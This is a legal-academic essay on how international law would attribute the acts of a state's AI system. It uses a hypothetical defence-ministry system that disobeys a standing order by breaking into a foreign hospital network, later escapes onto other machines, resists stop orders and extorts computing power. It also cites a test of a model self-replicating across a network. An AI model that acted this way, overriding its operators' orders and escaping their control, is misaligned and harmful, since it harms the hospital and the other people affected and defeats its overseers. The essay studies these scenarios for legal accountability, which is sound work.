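The reply is much stronger if the state has itself designated the system as an organ. A government that passes a law giving an AI system the status and powers of an official can hardly tell an injured neighbouring state that the law was meaningless, because the neighbour would be relying on the government's own choice. If the state never made such a choice, the argument has little support beyond the test of complete dependence.

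The argument from purpose is stronger than Gupta allows. Spain's point about proof applies at least as well to machines. If a state could disown a system that broke its orders, it could publicly order the system not to attack hospitals and train it to ignore the order, and outsiders would struggle to tell this from real disobedience. But the tool view also answers this problem, by holding the state responsible for its officials' decision to deploy the system. The case for a new rule therefore depends on situations the tool view handles badly, such as when officials are blameless or the harm comes long after deployment.

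Gupta would leave those situations to due diligence, and admits this has weaknesses. A state can plead that it made its best efforts or that nobody could have foreseen what a black-box system would do, though it would at least have to show that it had regulations in place. The established rule on cross-border harm also concerns harm with physical consequences, so it may not cover an intrusion that only copies or locks a hospital's files.

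### Albania's AI minister

Albania seems to offer a real example of a machine in public office. In January 2025 its government launched Diella, a virtual assistant on the state's public services website. In September Prime Minister Edi Rama presented Diella as a member of the new cabinet, in charge of public procurement, and promised that tenders would be free of corruption.

The legal basis for the post was a decree by President Bajram Begaj that made Rama responsible for creating the virtual minister and for its functioning. This was less than the announcement had suggested. Under Albania's constitution, only someone eligible to sit in parliament can be a minister, and the opposition called the appointment unconstitutional.

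The prime minister answers for Diella and is a state organ under every view. If Diella excluded a foreign company from a tender in breach of a trade treaty, Albania would be responsible, because its procurement authorities acted on the result and the prime minister was in charge of the system. A court would not need to decide whether Diella was an organ. The decree is in effect an example of the tool view.

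Later events have concerned the people around Diella more than its legal status. In October 2025 Rama announced that Diella would have 83 "children", assistants for the ruling party's members of parliament. In December a court placed the director and deputy director of the state agency that developed Diella under house arrest, after prosecutors accused them of rigging tenders. A true test of Article 4 would require a law that let a system make binding decisions in its own name, with no official answerable for them.

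### The three stages

In Stage 1, the organ view leads to the same conclusion as the tool view. The system disabled the server while carrying out a public function within its mandate, so the act is attributed to A.

The organ view is strongest in Stage 2. The system broke a standing order, but under Article 7 that does not prevent attribution. It was running on the ministry's computers, with the ministry's access, and doing the ministry's work when it entered the hospital network. B would not have to show that the decision to deploy the system caused the intrusion. But this assumes that the system is an organ, which at present is only a proposal. B would be wise to rely on the conduct of A's officials as well, unless A's own law had given the system official status.

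In Stage 3, loss of control does not by itself end an organ's status, as the Kwantung Army showed. A system that escaped to other computers and went on defending A's networks, using the ministry's credentials, would still appear to act for A. If it started extorting money for computing power, A would say it was now acting privately. B could answer that the officers who killed Caire also wanted money. The rule on private acts assumes that an official has a private life, and nobody has worked out how it applies to a machine.

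A could also announce that the system no longer had any public function, cancel its credentials and warn other states. This would resemble discharging a soldier, and would be a reasonable ground for no longer attributing the system's later acts to A. These steps would not affect A's responsibility for the hospital intrusion or for having let the system escape.

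## The view that it belongs to the state only while the state controls it

On the organ view, A would be responsible for its escaped system until A took away the system's official status, and perhaps for longer. Pacholska reports that a few scholars instead think a state is responsible for the conduct of a fully autonomous machine only if it has direct and effective control over that conduct, citing as an example a 2016 article on artificial superintelligence by J.-G. Castel and Matthew Castel. If they are right, attribution ends when control ends, without any announcement from A.

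"Effective control" is a technical term, which comes from cases about armed groups that a foreign government supported.

### Nicaragua, Tadić and Srebrenica

In the 1980s, rebels known as the contras fought the Sandinista government of Nicaragua with American help. Nicaragua sued the United States, and in 1986 the International Court of Justice found that the United States had largely financed, trained, equipped, armed and organised the main contra force. A former leader of that force swore that the CIA had chosen or approved its general staff and given it tactical orders, including to spare farms and crops in 1983 and to destroy them in 1984. Nicaragua argued that the contras had no real autonomy, so their killings and kidnappings of civilians were acts of the United States.

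The Court first considered whether the contras met the test of complete dependence. A committee of Congress had reported in 1983 that Washington's only control over them was the power to stop the aid. The Court thought this showed how much potential control Washington had over a force that could not manage without the aid, but it did not have enough evidence that American officials had used that potential to run the force. The Court also noted that the contras kept fighting after Congress stopped authorising military aid in October 1984. They had been completely dependent in the early years, but the evidence did not show that they still were.

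Nicaragua could also have won this claim by proving that the United States had "effective control" of the particular operations in which the contras committed the violations. Paying for the contras, choosing their targets and planning their operation as a whole was not enough, because the contras could still have killed civilians without American control. The United States was responsible only for its own conduct, which included producing a CIA manual that advised the contras to "neutralize" selected judges and officials.

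In 1999 the United Nations tribunal for the former Yugoslavia adopted a looser test. Some of the charges against Duško Tadić, a Bosnian Serb, depended on whether the war in Bosnia was international. The appeals chamber held that it was, because Yugoslavia had "overall control" of the Bosnian Serb forces. To have overall control of a group, a state must not only fund and arm it but also help plan and supervise its military operations. The test does not require proof that the state ran the operation in which the crime occurred. According to Chen and colleagues, those who favour this test use it only for organised groups and keep the strict test for individuals and loose networks.

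The International Court of Justice (2007) had to choose between the two tests in Bosnia's case against Serbia. In July 1995 Bosnian Serb forces killed over 7,000 Bosnian Muslim men after taking the town of Srebrenica. Bosnia asked for the looser test, but the Court refused because it would stretch the link between the conduct of a state's organs and the state's responsibility "almost to breaking point". The Court said that the tribunal tried individuals and had not needed to rule on the responsibility of states. It added that a government can be involved enough in a war to make it international without being responsible for every act in it. Bosnia therefore had to prove that Serbia gave instructions for each operation or had effective control over it, and the Court did not relax this requirement for genocide.

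Bosnia could not prove complete dependence either. Yugoslavia, as the state was then called, paid the salaries of some Bosnian Serb officers and gave their army vital support. But the two leaderships had disagreed over strategy, and the Court took this as evidence of the Bosnian Serbs' limited but real independence. If the Court had found complete dependence, everything the Bosnian Serbs did in that role would have counted as Yugoslavia's act, whereas effective control makes a state responsible only for the operation it controlled.

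The International Court of Justice still found that Serbia had breached its own duty under the Genocide Convention to try to prevent the massacre (*Summary of the Judgment of 26 February 2007*, 2007). Serbia had undeniable influence over the Bosnian Serbs and could hardly have been unaware of the serious risk, yet it did nothing and claimed to be powerless. Bosnia had to show that Serbia had means of trying to stop the killing and plainly did not use them, but not that Serbia could certainly have stopped it.

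Most courts and scholars now prefer effective control, and Chen and colleagues cite the Netherlands, Brazil, Norway and Ireland as applying it to cyber operations. They report an argument that overall control would suit cyber operations better, because governments often work through hackers whose ties to them are informal or deniable. But they think it is too early to say that the law has adopted this view, and many hacker groups are too loosely organised to meet the tribunal's overall control test.

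### The objection that these tests are for outsiders

The best argument for Castel and Castel's position comes from the 2007 judgment, in which the Court called it a fundamental principle that a state is responsible only for its own conduct. If A can no longer influence what a system does, it is hard to see how the system's conduct is still A's own.

But all three cases were about people outside the state. The Court turned to effective control only after finding that the killers at Srebrenica were neither organs of Yugoslavia nor equivalent to organs. The test is meant to make a state responsible for the conduct of some outsiders. Castel and Castel would use it to release a state from responsibility for its own equipment, which is nearly the opposite. A state's responsibility for a shell its army fires does not depend on whether the army controls the shell in flight.

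The Court also explained that a state is responsible for outsiders it controls because its own organs gave the instructions or exercised the control. The state is responsible for what those organs did. On the tool view, the officials who deployed the ministry's system already link the state to the system's acts in this way.

I find this objection convincing for a system that is still under the ministry's control, but less so for one that has escaped. As Pacholska notes, international law has no general rules on a state's responsibility for its inanimate objects, only special ones for things such as space objects. So the objection shows that nobody designed the control tests for equipment, but not that a state remains responsible for its equipment forever. A rule in the law of the sea suggests that this responsibility can end.

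### The warship whose crew has mutinied

Piracy is violence, detention or robbery that the crew or passengers of a private ship commit for private ends against another ship on the high seas. A navy's ship therefore cannot ordinarily commit it. But under Article 102 in the *Provisions of United Nations Convention on the Law of the Sea*, which are attached to a British statute, if the crew of a warship or other government ship mutinies and takes control of it, the law treats their acts of piracy like those of a private ship. Article 16 of the 1958 convention, reproduced in the *Provisions of Geneva Convention on the High Seas* (1991), has almost the same wording. According to *Circular Letter 3180*, a document on national piracy laws, the UN convention's piracy rules also reflect customary law.

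Under Article 104, a ship may keep its nationality although it has become a pirate ship, and the law of the state that gave the nationality decides whether it does. This rule also goes back to the 1958 convention, where, as Elagab records, it was Article 18. It differs from an older idea that pirates had cut themselves off from every state. Shearer (2017), in *Piracy*, explains that navies could stop pirate ships on the high seas because pirates acknowledged no allegiance to any flag, even if they flew one.

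If the crew of one of A's frigates locks up the officers and robs a tanker from State B, the robbery is not A's act. The convention does not mention attribution, but it treats the robbery like one committed by a private ship, and private conduct is not generally attributable to a state. The frigate can still have A's nationality, and A still owns it, since mutineers do not acquire a ship by stealing it. Article 95 gives warships on the high seas complete immunity from other states, but other navies may seize this one as a pirate ship. A ship can therefore keep its owner and nationality after it has lost its immunity and its acts are no longer attributable to the state.

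The change need not be permanent. Under Article 103, a ship that has committed piracy remains a pirate ship only while the guilty persons control it. If loyal officers retake the frigate and then fire on a fishing boat, the shooting is A's act.

A might also be responsible for the mutiny's consequences because of its own negligence. International law similarly does not attribute the conduct of rebels on land to the state unless they win. But in the Solis case of 1928, a claims commissioner qualified this principle, saying that it protects a government only if it has acted in good faith and has not been negligent in suppressing the revolt. By analogy, a navy that ignored months of warnings about the frigate would be responsible for its own negligence.

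The comparison with AI works best when people take the system over. If thieves seize the ministry's system and use it to rob banks, their position is much like that of the mutineers. The comparison is less exact when the system itself stops obeying, because the system is then both ship and crew. The convention assumes that there are "persons in dominant control", whom a court can punish, and an escaped system may have none. Article 102 is also limited to piracy for private ends, so it would not cover mutineers who shelled a port for political reasons. The article is a precedent for the idea that a warship's acts can stop counting as the state's while the state still owns the ship, but it is not a rule that B or A could apply directly to software.

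### Conduct that a state adopts afterwards

A state can also become responsible for conduct it never controlled. In November 1979 militants seized the United States embassy in Tehran and held its staff hostage. In its 1980 judgment, the International Court of Justice held that Iran was at first responsible only for failing to protect the embassy. Ayatollah Khomeini then announced that the occupation would continue in order to put pressure on the United States, and other Iranian authorities endorsed this. The Court held that their decision turned the continuing occupation into an act of the Iranian state.

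Article 11 of the Articles on State Responsibility generalises from such cases. Adoption must be clear and unequivocal. Praising the conduct is not enough, and neither, according to Chen and colleagues, is quietly benefiting from it. They add that the acceptance must come from the highest level of government, and mention a suggestion that a state may adopt a private cyber operation by using its own capabilities to protect the operation from attempts to stop it.

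A state can adopt past conduct as well as future conduct. The International Law Commission accepts that a state may adopt conduct that it tried to prevent and deeply regrets. A could therefore accept responsibility for everything its escaped system had done, perhaps to settle a dispute with B, without having any control over the system. This is an exception to the view that control is decisive, but it applies only if A chooses to accept responsibility.

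### What control of an AI system consists of

The judges in these cases looked at money, training, orders and the power to cut off support. An AI system has rough equivalents, and an investigator could check each separately.

| Part of control | What an investigator could check | Closest fact in the case of the contras |
|---|---|---|
| Giving it goals | Which instructions the ministry gave, and whether the system acts on new ones | The CIA's orders about farms and crops |
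| Watching it | Whether logs reach staff, and how soon | American knowledge of what the contras were doing |
| Stopping it | When staff last tested a stop order, and whether it worked | The end of military aid, after which the fighting continued |
| Retraining it | Who holds the weights, and whether the ministry can replace the running version | Training the force and choosing its leaders |
| Supplying computing power | Who owns or pays for the machines | Money, weapons and supply aircraft |

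A state can have some parts of control over an AI system but not others. For example, a ministry may pay for a system's computers but be unable to stop the system if it has copied itself elsewhere. It may also receive perfect logs of an operation that it cannot interrupt.

The parts also differ in legal weight. Computing power is like aid, because the power to cut it off is a form of potential control, and in 1986 the Court wanted evidence that the United States had used its potential control. A stop button that nobody has pressed is also only potential control. Chen and colleagues describe effective control as control over the specific operation from beginning to end, including the power to frustrate it. For an AI system, that depends on whether staff knew about the operation while it was under way and could have ended it in time. If an intrusion takes four seconds, they almost certainly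 could not, even with a good stop button. B has a much better case if it takes three days and staff can see the logs.

Retraining matters more to whether the system depends on the state than to whether the state controlled a specific operation. The contras included former members of the old regime's National Guard, who had been fighting the Sandinistas before the United States got involved, and the Court was not satisfied that the United States had created the force. A system that the ministry trained from the beginning had no aims before that training. A finished model that the ministry bought and adjusted is more like the contras.

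### The tests applied to the three stages

In Stage 1 the system disables the server within its mandate. Article 8 covers instructions, direction and control as alternatives, and B's best argument would be that the mandate was an instruction. Chen and colleagues say that instructions need not be very detailed. Effective control would be harder to prove, because nobody in the ministry directed this act. Overall control is easy to show on the facts, if a court will treat a single system like an organised group. There is also a good case for complete dependence, since the system gets its goals, its machines and its training from the ministry.

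Stage 2 shows that effective control is a poor test for a state's own system. The hospital intrusion broke a standing order, so it was outside the instructions. Under the Commission's commentary on Article 8, a system that ignores a particular order may still be under effective control, but B would have to show that the ministry controlled the intrusion itself. B would probably fail if the system finished before anyone read the logs, even though it ran on the ministry's own machines and staff could have unplugged it at any time. A would then be better off if its staff were inattentive.

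The other tests give a more sensible result in Stage 2. The ministry had overall control because it organised and supervised the system's work in general. The system also could not have run without the ministry's computers, which supports a finding of complete dependence. A could argue that the system's disobedience proves its independence, as disagreements over strategy did for the Bosnian Serbs, but they had their own army and territory.

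By Stage 3 the ministry cannot give the system goals or stop it, and the system runs on somebody else's machines. The ministry may still hold the original weights, but retraining those would not change the escaped copy. The ministry therefore no longer has effective control. It has also lost overall control, because its past help with organisation and planning does not amount to supervising the system now. The system is no longer completely dependent on the ministry, since it keeps working without the ministry's support, as the contras did without American military aid. Unless A adopts the system's conduct, that conduct is not A's under any of these tests.

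A might still have some influence over the system. It could cancel credentials the system is using, tell the owners of the machines what to look for, or share what it knows about the system's weaknesses. Belgrade's failure to use its influence was a breach because the Genocide Convention imposed a duty to prevent genocide. B would need to find a comparable duty, probably due diligence. It could then claim for A's inaction even though the system's acts were no longer A's.

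The Court's general rule is that a party asserting a fact must prove it. When a victim blames a state for the acts of outsiders, the victim must prove that the state controlled them. But a ministry's own system is more like a warship, which is taken to be acting for its state until a mutiny is shown. On that approach, B would only have to trace the intrusion to the ministry's system, and A would have to prove that it had lost control of the system before the intrusion began.

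The warship rule also suggests how much A would have to prove. It requires the crew to have taken control of the ship, and refusing an order is not enough. In Stage 2 the system has refused an order, but the ministry can still switch it off, so A has not lost control. In Stage 3 A has lost control, provided it can show that its stop orders failed and that it had no other practical way to shut the system down.

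## The view that nationality should come from registration, as for ships, aircraft and satellites

A frigate can keep its nationality after a mutiny because its nationality does not depend on who commands it. Most ships, aircraft and satellites are tied to a state by an entry in a register. States could register their AI systems in the same way, and a victim could then look up which state a system belonged to without finding out who had ordered what.

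### Ships and the genuine link

Under Article 91 of the United Nations Convention on the Law of the Sea, each state sets its own conditions for granting its nationality to ships. These can range from requiring local owners to accepting anyone who pays the fee. A ship must sail under one flag only, and if it switches between flags for convenience, other states may treat it as having no nationality.

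On the high seas, a ship is normally subject only to its flag state, so the flag state has to keep order on board. Article 94 of the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea requires it to keep a register, exercise effective control, have its ships surveyed, check the qualifications of their officers, and investigate serious accidents.

Article 91 adds that "there must exist a genuine link between the State and the ship," but the convention does not define "genuine link". Cavalcanti de Mello Filho (2025), in *From ‘Flags of Convenience’ to ‘Flags of Deceit’*, traces the phrase to the International Law Commission's work in the 1950s. At the time, shipowners were moving to the open registers of Panama, Liberia and Honduras, and critics doubted that such states could control foreign-owned ships. The Commission proposed that recognition of a ship's nationality depend on a genuine link. The 1958 conference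 on the law of the sea kept the link requirement but dropped the words about recognition.

In the *Saiga* case, Guinea argued that it did not have to recognise the tanker *Saiga*'s Vincentian nationality, because St Vincent and the Grenadines had no jurisdiction over the owner or operator. The International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea rejected this in 1999. It held that the requirement of a genuine link between a ship and its flag state exists to help flag states carry out their duties, and gives other states no ground for challenging a registration. A state that suspects a flag state is not properly controlling a ship may report this to the flag state, which must then investigate.

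### Nottebohm and its critics

The idea of a genuine link is better known from a dispute about a person. Friedrich Nottebohm, a German, had lived and done business in Guatemala since 1905. In October 1939, a month after Germany attacked Poland, he applied for the nationality of neutral Liechtenstein, where one of his brothers lived. He asked Liechtenstein to waive its three-year residence requirement, and agreed to pay 37,500 Swiss francs and an annual tax. He took the oath of allegiance eleven days after applying.

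Guatemala later went to war with Germany, detained Nottebohm as an enemy alien in 1943 and took his property. Liechtenstein sued on his behalf, but the International Court of Justice rejected the claim by eleven votes to three in *Nottebohm Case (Second Phase)* (1955). The judges held that Guatemala did not have to accept his new nationality as a basis for the claim, since he had hardly any connection with Liechtenstein and had mainly wanted the protection of a neutral state. They did not consider whether his nationality was valid under Liechtenstein's own law.

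In *Nottebohm and ‘Genuine Link’*, Spiro (2019) argues that no such general requirement has ever existed. States had always decided for themselves who their nationals were. Earlier tribunals had weighed a person's ties to different countries only when a dual national was claiming against one of their own two states. Spiro's paper appeared in a series on investment migration, a field with an interest in letting states sell citizenship, but the United Nations' International Law Commission had already reached a similar conclusion. In its 2006 commentary on diplomatic protection, the Commission limited the *Nottebohm* judgment to its facts and warned that a strict test would leave millions of people without protection, because they have drifted away from the country whose nationality they hold.

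The argument returned in April 2025, when the European Union's Court of Justice ruled against Malta's sale of citizenship to investors. Van den Brink, in *Why bother with legal reasoning?*, points out that the main part of the judgment never mentions a genuine link, and that the Nottebohm case was about recognising a nationality, not acquiring one. An essay on Verfassungsblog (2025) disagrees, arguing that the genuine link is present "in disguise" in the court's demand for a special relationship of solidarity and good faith between a state and its nationals.

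Most objections to requiring a genuine link are about people, who emigrate and who suffer if no state will protect them. These objections have much less force for software, because requiring a state to actually operate or supervise an AI system before giving it a nationality would not leave any person without protection. The difference between granting a nationality and recognising it also matters for software. State A could declare in its own law that a system has A's nationality, and state B might still refuse to accept this if A had nothing to do with the system beyond collecting a fee.

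### Aircraft and space objects

The rule for aircraft is simpler. Under Article 17 of the Chicago Convention of 1944, an aircraft has the nationality of the state in which it is registered, and Article 18 rules out valid registration in two states at once. The convention does not require a genuine link between the aircraft and the state. But it covers only civil aircraft, not those in military, customs or police service. Warships are also generally absent from merchant registers, since their nationality comes from belonging to a state's armed forces. The ordinary registers for ships and aircraft therefore leave out much of the equipment that governments use for official purposes, which is the closest comparison for a defence ministry's AI system.

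Space law covers government equipment. Under Article VIII of the Outer Space Treaty of 1967, the state that registers a space object keeps jurisdiction and control over it, and its ownership does not change. The Registration Convention, which opened for signature in 1975, requires states to register what they launch and to give the United Nations basic details such as the date and place of launch, the orbit and the general function. This includes military satellites, though states usually describe them vaguely.

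Article VI of the Outer Space Treaty makes a state responsible for its national activities in space, including those of private companies, which it must authorise and continually supervise. This goes well beyond the ordinary rules of attribution. Article VII makes every launching state liable for damage, including any state that launches the object, pays another to launch it, or provides the territory or facility, so a single satellite can have several launching states. The Liability Convention of 1972 requires proof of fault for damage to another satellite in space, but not for damage on the ground or to aircraft in flight.

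Loss of control does not end this liability. In January 1978 the Soviet satellite Cosmos 954, which carried a nuclear reactor, fell out of orbit after its operators lost control of it. It scattered radioactive debris over northern Canada. Canada claimed about 6 million Canadian dollars, and in 1981 the Soviet Union agreed to pay 3 million. The settlement left the legal question open, but the convention did not require Canada to show that the Soviet Union could have steered the satellite away.

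### Machines without crews

Uncrewed machines already fit these rules poorly. Article 29 of the law of the sea convention defines a warship as a ship that belongs to a state's armed forces, bears the external marks of its nationality, is under the command of a commissioned officer, and has a crew under military discipline. On a literal reading, an uncrewed boat fails the last two conditions. One reply is that the officers and sailors who operate it from shore are its commander and crew. This works for a boat steered by remote control, but it is much less convincing if the boat chooses its own course and the staff ashore only read its reports.

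On 15 December 2016 a Chinese navy ship took an American underwater drone from the South China Sea, about 50 nautical miles from Subic Bay in the Philippines, while a US Navy survey ship was trying to recover it. The United States called the drone a sovereign immune vessel and demanded it back. China said its sailors had found an unidentified device and picked it up to protect passing ships. China returned the drone five days later, so no tribunal ruled on the matter.

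The drone had no crew, but it did not have to be a warship to qualify for immunity. Article 96 also gives complete immunity on the high seas to ships that a state owns or operates and uses only for non-commercial government service, and these don't need a military crew. However, the convention never defines "ship", and lawyers can argue that a small glider is only a piece of equipment. The drone's ownership was never seriously in doubt, and the dispute was about what protection it had as American government property.

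Article 31 of the same United Nations (1982) convention comes closest to linking a flag with responsibility. If a warship or other non-commercial government ship breaks international law or the coastal state's rules on passage, the flag state is responsible for any loss or damage this causes the coastal state. The article does not require proof that the captain was following orders.

### Satellites that decide for themselves

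In *Artificial Intelligence and State Responsibility under the Outer Space Treaty*, Long considers "intelligent space objects", satellites that learn from experience and act without human approval. If such a satellite changes orbit and hits another country's satellite, the victim has to show that the launching state, or persons for whom it is responsible, were at fault. Long argues that a machine's decision is not any person's fault, and that choosing to install AI should not by itself count as fault, because liability that broad would hold back the technology.

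Gaeta would reject this reasoning, which is more a policy argument than a reading of the treaty. The treaty does not prevent a victim from arguing that engineers were at fault for choosing or testing the software badly.

Long also suggests that a state may breach Article VIII by letting a satellite make its own decisions, because the state then fails to keep control of it. But the article can equally mean that the state keeps its legal authority over the object, as it does over a dead satellite that nobody can steer. Long then worries that states could escape Article VIII by not registering their intelligent satellites, which Long says nothing requires them to do. But the Registration Convention does require its parties to register them. Leaving a satellite off the register would not remove liability for damage either, because that depends on the launch. Long ends by relying on the duty of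 supervision in Article VI.

If a state's obligations depend on registration, it can avoid them by not registering. Space law largely prevents this by attaching liability to the launch, which is very hard to hide. The problem is more serious for AI because a state can easily switch on a program in secret.

### What registering an AI system would involve

*An Economy of AI Agents* (2025) notes that AI agents lack the identity and registration systems that people and companies rely on. Some governments have taken first steps toward registering AI systems. The EU's AI Act requires providers of certain high-risk systems to enter them in a database before selling them or putting them into service. In November 2026 Singapore was assessing whether it needed a national registry for AI agents.

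*Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) proposes a much more ambitious scheme, in which every AI agent that does anything of consequence would have to be registered to an identified person, company or public body that answers for it. A founding record, which the paper compares to a birth certificate, would state who owns the agent and how it was created. A separate mandate would set out what the agent may do, when it must refer a matter to a person, and how its owner can shut it down. The public register would contain only the agent's identity and later changes in its ownership or legal status, while detailed logs would stay private. A government could run the register or accredit an operator independent of the AI companies.

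Unregistered agents would be penalised by exclusion: other parties' software would check an agent's credentials and refuse to deal with it if it had none. An agent that had copied itself without permission could not buy computing power or sell its work through participating firms. It could still break into a badly protected machine, as Blycha and colleagues acknowledge. They cite an Anthropic test in which an openly available model spread to all eight machines on a small network in four out of five trials, although the testers had made the intrusion step trivial. The scheme also works only to the extent that others join it.

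Blycha and colleagues compare their register to those of flag states, because a ship must register before an international voyage and somebody identifiable is then responsible for it. But their proposal sets a condition for acting in a country's economy and does not assign nationality. A foreign company's agent could meet the condition without becoming Australian, just as a foreign airline can get permission to land in Sydney while its aircraft keep their own nationality.

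Their plans for the armed forces come closer to nationality. Each state would enter its military systems on its own register, which would list the defence department as the responsible body and name an officer accountable for each system. Each system would carry its own state's restrictions, and the software on both sides would check these before allied systems shared targets or gave each other tasks. This would answer much of Air University's question about whose rules bind which software in a coalition. Another check would detect whether a system had changed since its legal review.

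*How to Count AIs* (2026) instead proposes a national registry of "A-corps", corporations through which AI agents would act and which would tie the agents' actions to known people. Countries could recognise each other's A-corps as they recognise foreign companies. An A-corp would probably have the nationality of the state where it was incorporated, as companies normally do, but that nationality would belong to the corporation and not to the model it runs.

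The effect of registration would therefore depend on how the law classifies an AI system. *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* (Alexander, Simon and Pinard, 2025) explains that most legal systems divide the world into subjects, which have rights and duties, and objects, which do not. AI systems are objects wherever the law has ruled on the matter. One kind of subject is the corporation, which the law creates and can abolish. The other is the human being, who exists whatever the law does. The law recognises human beings by giving them a legal identity, usually through birth registration, and recognition of their citizenship may depend on that registration.

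If an AI system is an object, a register can allocate it to a state, as it does a ship. If it is a corporation, registration creates the legal person. If some future system had a claim to personhood by its own nature, an entry would be more like a birth certificate, which is evidence of a child's nationality but usually not the reason for it. A state could not then remove the system's nationality as easily as it strikes a ship off a register. Alexander and colleagues think treating some future systems as objects will strain the law, for example if people want to marry a companion robot or leave it money. A ministry's network-defence system does not raise that problem, so the comparison with ships is reasonable for now. Cavalcanti de Mello Filho notes that several scholars would rather speak of the "allocation" of ships than their nationality, since ships are property. "Allocation" would be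 a better word for a ministry's software too.

### Flags of convenience and copied software

More than 70 per cent of the world's merchant fleet is on registers open to foreign owners, often called flags of convenience. These registers are not always poorly controlled. Cavalcanti de Mello Filho points out that Liberia and the Marshall Islands have respected registers, which rely on inspection firms and the power to strike off bad ships. Worse, the operators of some registers knowingly shelter old tankers carrying sanctioned oil. A company based in the United Arab Emirates ran Gabon's register, which by 2024 was growing faster than any other by tonnage. States that register AI systems would face the same temptation, because the state that made the fewest checks would attract the most business.

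A government could also use a foreign register for its own systems. In 1987, during the Iran–Iraq war, Kuwait's state tanker company moved eleven ships to the American flag through a company in Delaware so that the US Navy would protect them. The ships gained American nationality, but the Kuwaiti state still ultimately owned them. If A put its AI system on another state's register, a rule that attributed conduct to the state of registry would make the wrong government responsible. The Articles on State Responsibility avoid this mistake because attribution under them does not depend on where A registers its equipment.

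Copying is a harder problem. A ship can be in only one place, and an inspector can match it to its entry by looking at the hull, but anyone who obtains an AI system's weights can run a second copy. If every copy needs its own entry, an escaped copy is unregistered and has no nationality, so A benefits from the escape. If copies inherit the original's entry, A is tied to every copy that strangers make. Blycha and colleagues would give each sub-agent its own entry under that of the agent that created it. This deals with copies that an owner makes, but not with copies that nobody reports. Every test has to settle which copy counts as "the system", but the problem is worse here because a register has to list separate things.

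### The three stages

In Stage 1, if A has registered its system, the system has A's nationality, but that alone does not make the disabling of the server A's act. The acts of private ships do not count as acts of their flag state, which is responsible only for its own failure to supervise them. A treaty could go further for government systems, with a rule like Article 31 of the law of the sea convention or Article VI of the Outer Space Treaty, but no treaty does this for software. B would still have to rely on Article 4 and the conduct of A's officials, though it could use the register entry as evidence that the ministry ran the system. If A had kept the system off every register, as it might with a secret one, this view would not help B.

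The hospital intrusion in Stage 2 does not change the system's nationality, because breaking a standing order does not affect its registration. Under a rule modelled on Article 31, A would also be responsible for the intrusion, whatever the system's orders were. The space rules would help B less than they appear to, because the Liability Convention covers only death, injury, harm to health, and loss of or damage to property. A patient's death would count, but it is uncertain whether copied or locked files would.

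In Stage 3 the system still has A's nationality. Cavalcanti de Mello Filho observes that a ship keeps its nationality, and the flag state still has its duties, even when that state has no effective control over the ship. By analogy, A would still have to do what it could to find and stop the system.

However, A could not insist that only A may deal with the escaped system. Cavalcanti de Mello Filho argues that other states may disregard a flag state's exclusive authority over a ship if the flag state is unwilling to control it. One of the precedents fits Stage 3 even better, because it concerned a government that was unable to control the ships. In the 1820s Britain authorised its navy to seize armed ships under the Greek flag because the Greek authorities, "however willing", could not restrain them. On that reasoning, B could disable the system without A's permission.

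The escaped system's nationality does not settle whether its conduct is A's own. The rule on mutinied warships suggests that it is not, while the liability of launching states suggests that A should pay for the damage anyway. A treaty would have to choose between these approaches and stop A from deleting the register entry the day after the escape. Space law provides a model, since a launching state remains a launching state whatever later happens to the register. The equivalent for software would be the state that first put the system into operation. But an AI system, unlike a satellite, can multiply and may be retrained by strangers, so a treaty would have to set a limit on that state's liability. The drafters of the space treaties never had to decide when a launching state's liability should end.

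## The view that nationality follows the maker, its owners and its materials

Many officials judge an AI system's nationality by which company built it, who owns that company, and which models and data went into it. Politicians do this when they call one model American and another Chinese. The approach needs no register, and the law already does something similar for companies. A treaty could instead tie a system to the state that first put it into operation.

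### How a company gets its nationality

A company can take its nationality from the state where its founders incorporated it, or from the people who control it. International law mostly uses incorporation. The leading case concerned the Barcelona Traction, Light and Power Company, whose subsidiaries supplied much of Catalonia's electricity. Its founders had incorporated it in Toronto in 1911, but Belgium said that Belgians owned most of its shares. A Spanish court declared the company bankrupt in 1948, and Belgium later sued Spain over the shareholders' losses.

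In 1970 the International Court of Justice rejected the claim by fifteen votes to one. It held that ordinarily only the company's own state, Canada, could claim for an injury to the company. The company had kept its accounts and share register in Canada for over fifty years, but the Court did not make such a genuine link a general requirement. It also feared confusion if every shareholder's state could sue, because shares are widely scattered and often change hands.

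Courts and governments look at control when they worry about who benefits from a company. In Daimler v Continental Tyre (1916), most of the judges in the House of Lords accepted that an English company could have enemy character if people in Germany controlled it. Germans held all but one of the company's shares. The International Law Commission combined the tests of incorporation and control in its 2006 text on diplomatic protection. A company has the nationality of the state where it is incorporated, unless foreigners control it, it does no substantial business there, and another state has both its management and its financial control.

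### American laws on where an AI comes from

The United States has begun to sort AI systems in a similar way. Section 1532 of its defence authorisation act for 2026 requires the Department of Defense to remove "covered artificial intelligence" from its systems and forbids contractors to use it on the department's contracts, according to the text in AGORA's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1532*. The section became law on 18 December 2025, according to Crowell & Moring's *The FY 2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2025).

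The term means "any artificial intelligence, or successor artificial intelligence, developed by the Chinese company DeepSeek". It also covers AI from High Flyer, which the law firm Freshfields identifies as DeepSeek's parent. The ban extends to AI from any entity that High Flyer owns, funds or supports, or in which it has at least a 20 per cent stake.

Other Chinese developers fall into a wider class of "covered artificial intelligence companies". A company is covered if it is on certain government lists, is domiciled in a covered nation, or is subject to unmitigated foreign ownership, control or influence by such a nation. The Secretary of Defense only has to consider excluding these companies' products. The Secretary can also waive either prohibition for purposes such as research or counterterrorism.

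The section identifies a maker and its financial ties, but it is unclear about derivative models, which a developer makes by further training someone else's weights (the learned numbers that make up a model). If an American firm retrains DeepSeek's weights, the result could be called a "successor". But the phrase "developed by" also applies to successors, and the American firm would say it developed this one itself.

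U.S. Congress' *No Adversarial AI Act* (2025) would go further. It would have a federal council list "any artificial intelligence that is produced or developed by a foreign adversary", and agencies would have to consider removing listed products. According to Akin's *U.S. Lawmakers Introduce No Adversarial AI Act* (2025), the adversaries are currently China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. Read literally, a private Chinese company's model would be on the list only if China itself had produced it. But the bill also uses the term "foreign adversary entity". An amendment submitted to the House Rules Committee (2025) defines that term, and any one of these is enough:

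- being an adversary state;
- being a foreign person that has its domicile, headquarters or principal place of business in an adversary state, or is organised under that state's laws;
- having such states or persons as owners of at least a 20 per cent stake;
- being subject to the direction or control of an adversary.

Company law usually tries to give each company one nationality. This definition allows more than one because its purpose is to keep risky products out of government. A firm incorporated in Delaware and run from California would meet it if Chinese investors held a fifth of the shares, even if they had no say in the product. If several countries adopted such rules, each could treat the same model as foreign.

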